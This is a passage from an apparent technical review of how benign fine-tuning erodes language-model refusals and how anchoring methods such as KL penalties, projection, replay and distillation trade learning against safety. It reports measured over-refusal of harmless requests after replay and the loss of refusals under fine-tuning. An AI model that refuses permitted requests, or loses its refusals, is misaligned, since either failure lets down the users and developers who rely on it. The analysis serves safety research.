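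EWC helped a little, but its advantage in the medical test may be noise. The ASRs are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests the test used 200 requests. At that sample size, a 4.5-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. In the financial test, EWC prevented almost none of the damage. The weaknesses of diagonal Fisher penalties could explain this, but so could a poorly chosen penalty strength λ.

The team also compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. The average stayed above 0.988 even though refusals collapsed, and most of the change came in the first 50 to 250 steps. The change was concentrated in layers 28 to 32 for code and financial data, and in layers 18 to 22 for medical data. Small changes in the later layers were evidently enough to make refusals collapse, which agrees with the evidence that the size of the drift predicts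 the damage poorly.

Their own method repeatedly searches for a small disturbance that moves the model's answers furthest, as measured by KL divergence, from those of a frozen aligned copy, and trains the model to resist it. It also penalises changes in activations, most heavily in the layers that drift most. After training on code, the ASR was 2.5%, and the model solved 78% of the problems in a coding test on its first attempt, compared with 72% after plain fine-tuning, so the low ASR can't be explained by the model learning less. The benefit may come from the search, the activation penalty or staying close to the aligned model's answers. Comparing the method with a plain KL penalty, using the same prompts and training budget, would show how much the search adds.

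## How much learning an anchor must give up

With several anchoring methods, models kept most of their refusals and learned their tasks almost as well as without anchoring. But each test shows only how much learning one method gave up on one task, and a better method might have given up less. Finding the least that any anchor must give up requires a theory of the trade-off between learning and safety. For small updates, the task gradient g and the safety Fisher matrix F are enough to calculate this minimum.

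### The best small update

A small update Δθ lowers the task loss by about −gᵀΔθ and changes the answers to harmful requests by a KL of about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Suppose a developer will accept a KL of at most τ. Writing u = F^½Δθ turns this limit into ‖u‖² ≤ 2τ and the task gain into −(F^−½g)·u. A dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best possible gain is

√(2τ gᵀF⁻¹g),

and the update that achieves it is

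Δθ = −√(2τ / gᵀF⁻¹g) F⁻¹g.

*TeamTR* (2026), a paper about fine-tuning language models that work together, proves the same result for a general KL limit. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ shortens the update in sensitive directions and lengthens it in the others. The gain grows with √τ, so accepting four times the safety loss only doubles it.

The formula fails when a direction has no curvature, because F then has no inverse. The anchor doesn't limit the update in that direction, so the predicted gain is infinite. *TeamTR* avoids this by adding a small number to each diagonal entry of F, which makes the anchor limit the update in every direction. It is more natural to also limit the update's length, because no real task loss falls forever and both approximations hold only near θ*.

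The earlier example with weights a and c shows what happens then. The log-odds of refusing are 2.2 + 10a, the task score is −8a + 6c, and F is 9 along a and zero along c. If the update can be at most 0.1 long, the best results are:

| Allowed KL | Largest gain in task score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.0025 | 0.77 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 85% |
| 0.029 | 1.00 | 80% |

The last row is the plain gradient step. With no safety loss, the model still makes 60% of that gain by moving only along c. If it can move 0.167 along c, it makes the whole gain and still refuses 90% of the time. So in this model, an anchor reduces learning only when the task direction overlaps with safety and the weights can't move far enough in directions that don't affect safety to make up for it.

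This suggests that much benign erosion should be preventable with little loss of learning. By the earlier estimate for training on Alpaca, having less than one part in 10,000 of the update's squared length in the safety-sensitive subspace would be enough to explain the lost refusals, because the curvature there is high. If the task gradient has the same share in that subspace, removing that part leaves √(1 − 0.0001) of the gain from a step of the same length, a loss of 0.005%.

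The measured loss of learning is larger. In the *SafeAnchor* experiments of Guo, Wu and Yiu, ordinary LoRA raised the average task score from 38.2 to 62.7, while strict projection away from the safety subspace raised it to only 58.3, an 18% smaller gain. For overlap alone to explain this difference, about a third of the task gradient's squared length would have to lie in the protected subspace. But when the team relaxed the projection in the less sensitive layers, the task score rose to 60.8 and the safety score rose from 79.6 to 82.4. If both scores can improve at once, strict projection did not achieve the best possible trade-off, and at least part of the lost learning was due to the method.

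### When the aligned model is not at a minimum

The formula assumes that the safety loss is flat at θ*. If the loss slopes there, the developer needs a linear limit on safety as well as the quadratic one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a paper on reinforcement learning with safety limits, solves this case and shows that the best step is proportional to −H⁻¹(g + νb). Here b is the safety gradient, H is the matrix in the quadratic limit, and ν is a number that is zero unless the step would otherwise break the linear limit. The step therefore includes just enough of the safety gradient to stay within that limit. If the model starts out too unsafe, there may be no step within the quadratic limit that also satisfies the linear one, and the developer then has to repair safety before any more task training.

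Removing the first-order conflict still leaves some smaller damage. *SAVeR²* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which safety training has to protect a model's reasoning. Projection keeps the total first-order loss of reasoning at or below zero, and the paper bounds the remaining loss using the sum of the squared learning rates and gradient norms. If k steps with learning rate η cover a fixed training time T = kη, and the gradients stay about the same size, the sum of squared learning rates is kη² = Tη. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound. The drawback is mostly the extra computing time.

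### KL and refusals

The local model measures safety by KL, which can rise without changing a single refusal. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that scores based on a model's written answers stay exactly the same inside a basin, while scores based on likelihood change smoothly. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated that over 90% of random directions left the AdvBench score unchanged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. The model's wording often changed even where its answers stayed correct, so they argue that the flat region does not come only from rounding probabilities to a yes or no.

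A KL limit can forbid updates that would have done no visible harm, so it overestimates how much learning must be given up to preserve refusals well inside the basin. Near the edge, it can underestimate this. If a model always gives its most likely answer and assigns a 51% probability to refusing a request, a very small increase in KL can make it comply.

### Young's frontier

The "alignment tax" is the ability that a model loses when developers make it safer. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) assumes that safety and a given ability each correspond to a direction in one layer's activations, and derives the trade-off from the angle between these directions. Training shifts the average activations by a vector δ of length at most B. The safety gain ΔS and the ability gain ΔC are the lengths of δ's projections onto the two directions, with a minus sign if a projection points the opposite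 way.

If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain for a given change in ability is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

To see why, we can split δ into a part along the ability direction, with component ΔC, and a part at right angles to it, with length at most √(B² − ΔC²). The safety direction has a component of cos α along the first part and sin α along the second. Adding the two contributions gives the formula. For every ΔC between −B and B, some δ reaches the limit, so no method can do better under these assumptions.

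Fine-tuning reverses the roles, because the developer wants more ability with no loss of safety. The geometry is symmetrical, so the formula also holds with ΔS and ΔC exchanged. When the directions conflict, meaning that α is over 90 degrees, setting ΔS = 0 gives a largest possible gain of B sin α:

| Angle between the directions | Gain with no safety loss |
|---|---|
| 90° | B |
| 120° | 0.87B |
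| 143° | 0.60B |
| 170° | 0.17B |
| 180° | 0 |

In the example with weights a and c, the angle is 143 degrees, so the model could keep 60% of the gain. Even at 120 degrees, where the conflict is substantial, protecting safety reduces the gain by only 13%. The reduction becomes severe only when the directions are nearly opposite. Below 90 degrees there is no reduction, because moving straight towards the task also makes the model safer.

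Young's summary measure, the tax rate, hides this difference. It equals cos²α, so it is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, although the two goals help each other in one case and conflict in the other. Young also describes angles near zero as the hard case, in which any safety gain costs almost as much ability. At zero degrees the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so both rise together. The hard case is 180 degrees. (Young does allow for a "negative tax" elsewhere, where learning and safety support each other.)

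The length limit B applies equally in every direction. Young derives this limit from a KL penalty by replacing the Fisher matrix with its average eigenvalue, which removes the differences in curvature that make some small updates so harmful. A second version keeps the full matrix by first stretching each direction by the square root of its curvature. The same formula then holds, but with the angle measured after stretching. Two directions that are nearly perpendicular in ordinary activation space can conflict strongly after stretching, and the reverse can also happen.

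### Larger models

Young also predicts how the tax changes with the width d of the activations. A model has to fit many features into d dimensions, so even unrelated ones overlap a little. If the directions of m′ unrelated abilities are random, they contribute about m′/d to the tax rate. For 400 such abilities, that is 9.8% at a width of 4,096 and 4.9% at a width of 8,192. This contribution shrinks slowly as models grow, since the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 is only twice as wide as the 7-billion one. It doesn't shrink at all if the number of abilities grows in proportion to the width.

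The rest of the tax comes from abilities inherently related to safety, and Young expects this part to remain at any model size. One suggested example is persuasion, which may use the same understanding of a reader's beliefs as manipulation. Young proposes telling the two parts apart by measuring the tax for each ability across a family of models. If an ability's tax falls towards zero as the models get wider, its overlap with safety was incidental.

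No one appears to have published this measurement, and Young reports no experiments. The nearest evidence is in Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews earlier work, including a study in which training on human feedback made models with under about 10 billion weights worse at standard tests but improved those with 13 and 52 billion. Canale also measured how much computation it takes to correct certain faults in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The amount hardly changed with size for false answers, but for risky stated preferences it grew as size to the power 0.48, or about 11-fold for a 144-fold increase in size. The results for flattery and for a planted backdoor were inconclusive. None of this measures an angle between safety and a task, or the loss of refusals after harmless training.

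More direct evidence counts against Young's assumption that a single fixed direction represents safety. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. To try to preserve refusals, they added 500 examples that either taught the model fixed safe answers (replay) or trained it to match the original model's next-token scores (distillation). In Mistral, replay lowered the ASR from 52.1% to 1.0%, even though the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.72 with the original. Distillation kept the cosine at 0.98 but left the ASR at 46.7%.

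Removing each trained Llama model's own refusal direction from its activations eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after replay, so the replay-trained model must have relied on something else to refuse. A frontier based on the original direction would have counted the rotation as damage, even though the model refused more. Young presents the theory as local, and it may still describe small updates well, but it is little help in predicting the best that a long training run can do.

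### Four bounds on two strategies

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the losses of two common kinds of anchor. It defines the safety gap as the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss, and the capability gap as the same difference on the task data.

Developers often don't have the original safety data, so the first strategy adds λ times the loss on a substitute safety dataset to the task loss. Theorem 1 bounds the safety gap by a term of order 1/λ plus terms that measure how far the substitute's prompts and answers differ from the originals. Increasing λ reduces only the first term.

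Theorem 2 bounds the capability gap by

λ × Σ D̂(x) KL(μ̂(x) ‖ μ_f(x)),

where the sum runs over prompts x that occur in both the safety and the task data. D̂(x) is how often the prompt occurs in the safety data, and μ̂(x) and μ_f(x) are the answers that the safety data and the task data call for. If the shared prompts make up 1% of the safety data and the answers to them differ by a KL of 2, the bound is 0.02λ. If no prompt is shared, the bound is zero, and the model can learn the task perfectly.

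That conclusion depends on a strong assumption. The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task's answers to task prompts and the safety data's answers to all others. The paper assumes that the model can produce the right answers to each prompt, but the proof needs a single set of weights that produces all of them at once. It also needs training to find the best weights. Benign erosion happens because prompts share weights, so Theorem 2 assumes away much of the problem. The theorem is still useful because it shows that harmless examples and refusals in the data don't contradict each other when their prompts differ.

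The second strategy uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model. Theorem 3 shows that the safety gap then grows by at most L_s × ε, where L_s is the steepest slope of the safety loss in that region. Any guarantee based only on distance has to cover every direction the weights could move, so ε must be small enough for the direction that harms safety most.

Theorem 4 states that the capability gap falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′), where L′ limits how quickly the task gradient changes. The proof takes a gradient step of length ‖g‖/L′, which has to fit inside the allowed radius. Suppose the task loss is −2x + 2x² for a single weight x that starts at zero. Here ‖g‖ is 2 and L′ is 4, so the step is 0.5 long and the loss falls by 0.5, as the theorem states. If ε is only 0.1, the loss can fall by no more than 0.18. For a radius that is too short for the full step,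 the correct guarantee is

ε‖g‖ − ½L′ε²,

which also gives 0.18. The correction matters because tight radii are the ones a cautious developer would choose, and because the printed bound hides the cost of tightening them.

All four results are upper bounds on a strategy's loss, so the real loss could be far lower. For example, Theorem 2's bound rises with λ, but that doesn't prove that a heavier penalty makes the model learn less. Proving a fundamental limit would require a lower bound that applies to every method, and the paper doesn't give one. Young's frontier is a limit of this kind, but only for a linear model with a fixed length budget.

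### The Llama-2 experiment

To check the theory, Chen, Shen and colleagues trained the base Llama-2-7B model on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on other datasets and used loss to measure the two gaps.

As Theorem 1 suggests, the choice of substitute data affected how well the model preserved its fit to Orca. Alpaca questions with answers by GPT-4 worked better than the same questions with answers by an older model, and Orca itself worked best. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the safety gap and increased the capability gap. A dataset of code edits had the smallest capability gap, and the team attributes this to its prompts having little in common with Orca's. That fits Theorem 2 only loosely, because the theorem is about the number of identical prompts rather than similarity in general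 subject matter. The capability gaps may also differ because some datasets are easier to learn than others.

The distance limit kept the safety gap down but left a larger capability gap than the added data did. This is the most useful result for comparing kinds of anchor, but it doesn't directly measure refusals, because the experiment involved no harmful requests. The team measured safety as the loss on ordinary instructions, and a small rise in that loss could accompany a large drop in refusals or almost none.

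### Repeated fine-tuning

A developer who updates a model every few months may keep each change small and still end up with an unsafe model. The local formula shows how the changes add up. If k fine-tuning runs move the weights by δ₁ to δ_k, the total KL is about

½ (δ₁ + … + δ_k)ᵀ F (δ₁ + … + δ_k).

Multiplying this out gives one term for each run and one for each pair of runs. If the runs move the weights in independent random directions, the pair terms average to zero, so the expected KL after ten moves of equal length is ten times that of one. If all ten go in the same direction, the total move is ten times as long and the KL is a hundred times that of a single run.

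Real runs fall between these cases. Let ρ be the average pair term δᵢᵀFδⱼ divided by the average single term δᵢᵀFδᵢ. The KL after k runs is then k + k(k − 1)ρ times that of one run. With ten runs and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 19, compared with 10 for random drift, so even a slight common direction nearly doubles the damage. The reversion direction and the "danger directions" in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* suggest that ρ is positive.

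The drop in the refusal rate grows less steeply than KL. In the example with weights a and c, doubling the reduction in a quadruples the KL but only about doubles the drop in the refusal rate. Nikkumbh and colleagues found something similar when they applied a quarter of a real update to Tiny Aya. The share of flagged Korean answers rose by 4.0 points, compared with about 13 for the whole update. A square law would have predicted less than one point. They detected no fall in the task score at quarter strength, so a model can lose safety before a developer sees any sign of general damage.

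This makes it hard to infer the pattern of drift from safety scores. In the *SafeAnchor* experiments, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on medical, legal, coding, financial and then scientific data lowered the safety score by a cumulative 13, 30, 48, 59 and 67 points. The drop grows slightly faster than linearly over the first three stages, then slows as the score nears its floor. Linear growth could mean random drift if the score follows KL, or steady drift in one direction if it follows distance. Measuring the KL on a fixed set of harmful requests after every stage would distinguish the two.

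The order of the tasks also matters, which the simple sum can't explain. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama-3-8B without protection ended with an ASR between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending only on the order of the same three tasks. Science questions raised the ASR from 5.8% to 10.4% when they came first, but the sequences that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7%. Later training can also partly reverse the damage. In one Mistral run, the final round of code training lowered the ASR from 72.9% to 57.9%, which was still above the original level. The order would make no difference if F stayed fixed and each task always moved the weights in the same way, so either the sensitivity of the weights or the updates must have changed during training.

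An anchor for repeated training also needs a fixed reference. Suppose each run may move the model by a KL of 0.001 from where that run started, and every run moves it the full amount in the same direction. In the example with weights a and c, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 89% after one run and to 67% after ten, with a total KL of about 0.1 by the local formula. Measuring every run against the original aligned model would keep the total at 0.001. Guo, Wu and Yiu's KL penalty compares the model with the one from the previous stage, and their safety score still fell by about 2 points per stage over five stages. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's distillation always used the original model, and after three tasks neither model they tested had a higher average ASR than at the start. The two methods differ in too many other ways to show whether the choice of reference explains these results.

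With a fixed reference, all tasks share one safety budget, but this limits learning very little as long as unprotected directions remain. Guo, Wu and Yiu warn that a long sequence of tasks could use them up. They needed about 8 directions per layer to cover 90% of the safety curvature. A rank-16 LoRA addition to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, so if each task added 8 protected directions, it would take over 16,000 tasks to fill the space. A more likely problem is that a later task will need a protected direction.

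### When two datasets want different answers

No anchor can make a model fully fit two datasets that contain different answers to the same input. Suppose the safety data contain a refusal to a request and the task data contain an answer to it. If the refusal has weight λ in training and the answer has weight 1, the total loss is lowest when the model refuses with probability λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 90% for λ = 9. Moving the parameters further or in other directions doesn't change this, because the datasets themselves conflict, so the developer has to decide which answer is right.

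Benign data contain no harmful requests, so this conflict should arise only in borderline cases, such as a pharmacology question about lethal doses. Different requests can overlap inside the model without conflicting in this way. Writing an advertisement and helping someone manipulate another person may use the same skill, as Young suggests, but a model that can tell the two requests apart can help with one and refuse the other.

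### What the safety data leave out

An anchor based on behaviour protects only what its safety data represent. If one kind of request makes up 1% of all harmful requests, a random sample of 100 harmful prompts has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. With 500 prompts, the chance is below 1%. The mismatch terms in Theorem 1 describe the same problem, and no value of λ removes them.

Even with a well-chosen dataset, an anchor that limits only the average KL can miss failures on individual prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can meet an average limit while getting worse on a substantial share of the safety prompts. For example, a limit of 0.01 on the average KL over 100 prompts allows a KL of 1 on one prompt if the others don't change, which is enough to lower the refusal rate on that prompt from 90% to about 24%. The paper proposes also limiting how often such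 failures occur. Better data and stricter limits on individual prompts needn't reduce learning, as long as they don't introduce a conflict with the task.

### Safe weights further away

A limit on weight movement can reduce learning even when the data cover every kind of harmful request and don't conflict, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a feed-forward layer, together with all their connections, leaves every answer of the model unchanged but may move the weights a long way. A distance penalty would then penalise this harmless swap heavily.

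Safe weights can also lie along a curve. In the earlier example with the safety loss ½λ(s + 0.05x²)², where the task needs x to grow, the loss is zero at x = 2 if s is −0.2. An anchor that checks the model's answers to harmful requests allows the weights to move there. An anchor that keeps the weights within a distance of 1 of their starting point stops the model at half the gain. A projection that keeps s at zero lets x reach 2 but causes a safety loss of 2.0. The anchor that checks answers can avoid both problems, but training still has to find the safe route.

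Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. In the Llama-2 experiment, the distance limit restricted learning more than added data did. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, replay and distillation produced about the same task scores as plain training.

Task scores can leave out some of an anchor's side effects, though. Replay raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful from 13.0% to 66.4%, while distillation raised it only to 18.1%. Some of the replay examples were harmless requests with helpful answers. In a smaller test, increasing their share from 30% to 50% lowered the refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful by 11 to 15 points but raised ASR by 1 to 6 points.

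A developer can find out what is limiting a model. If letting the weights move further raises the task score and the model still refuses new harmful requests, the movement limit was too tight. If the model refuses the harmful prompts in the safety data but not new ones, the safety data are incomplete. If the model can't fit both the task and safety data however far the weights move, the developer should look for similar prompts with contradictory answers, and then for problems with the training itself.
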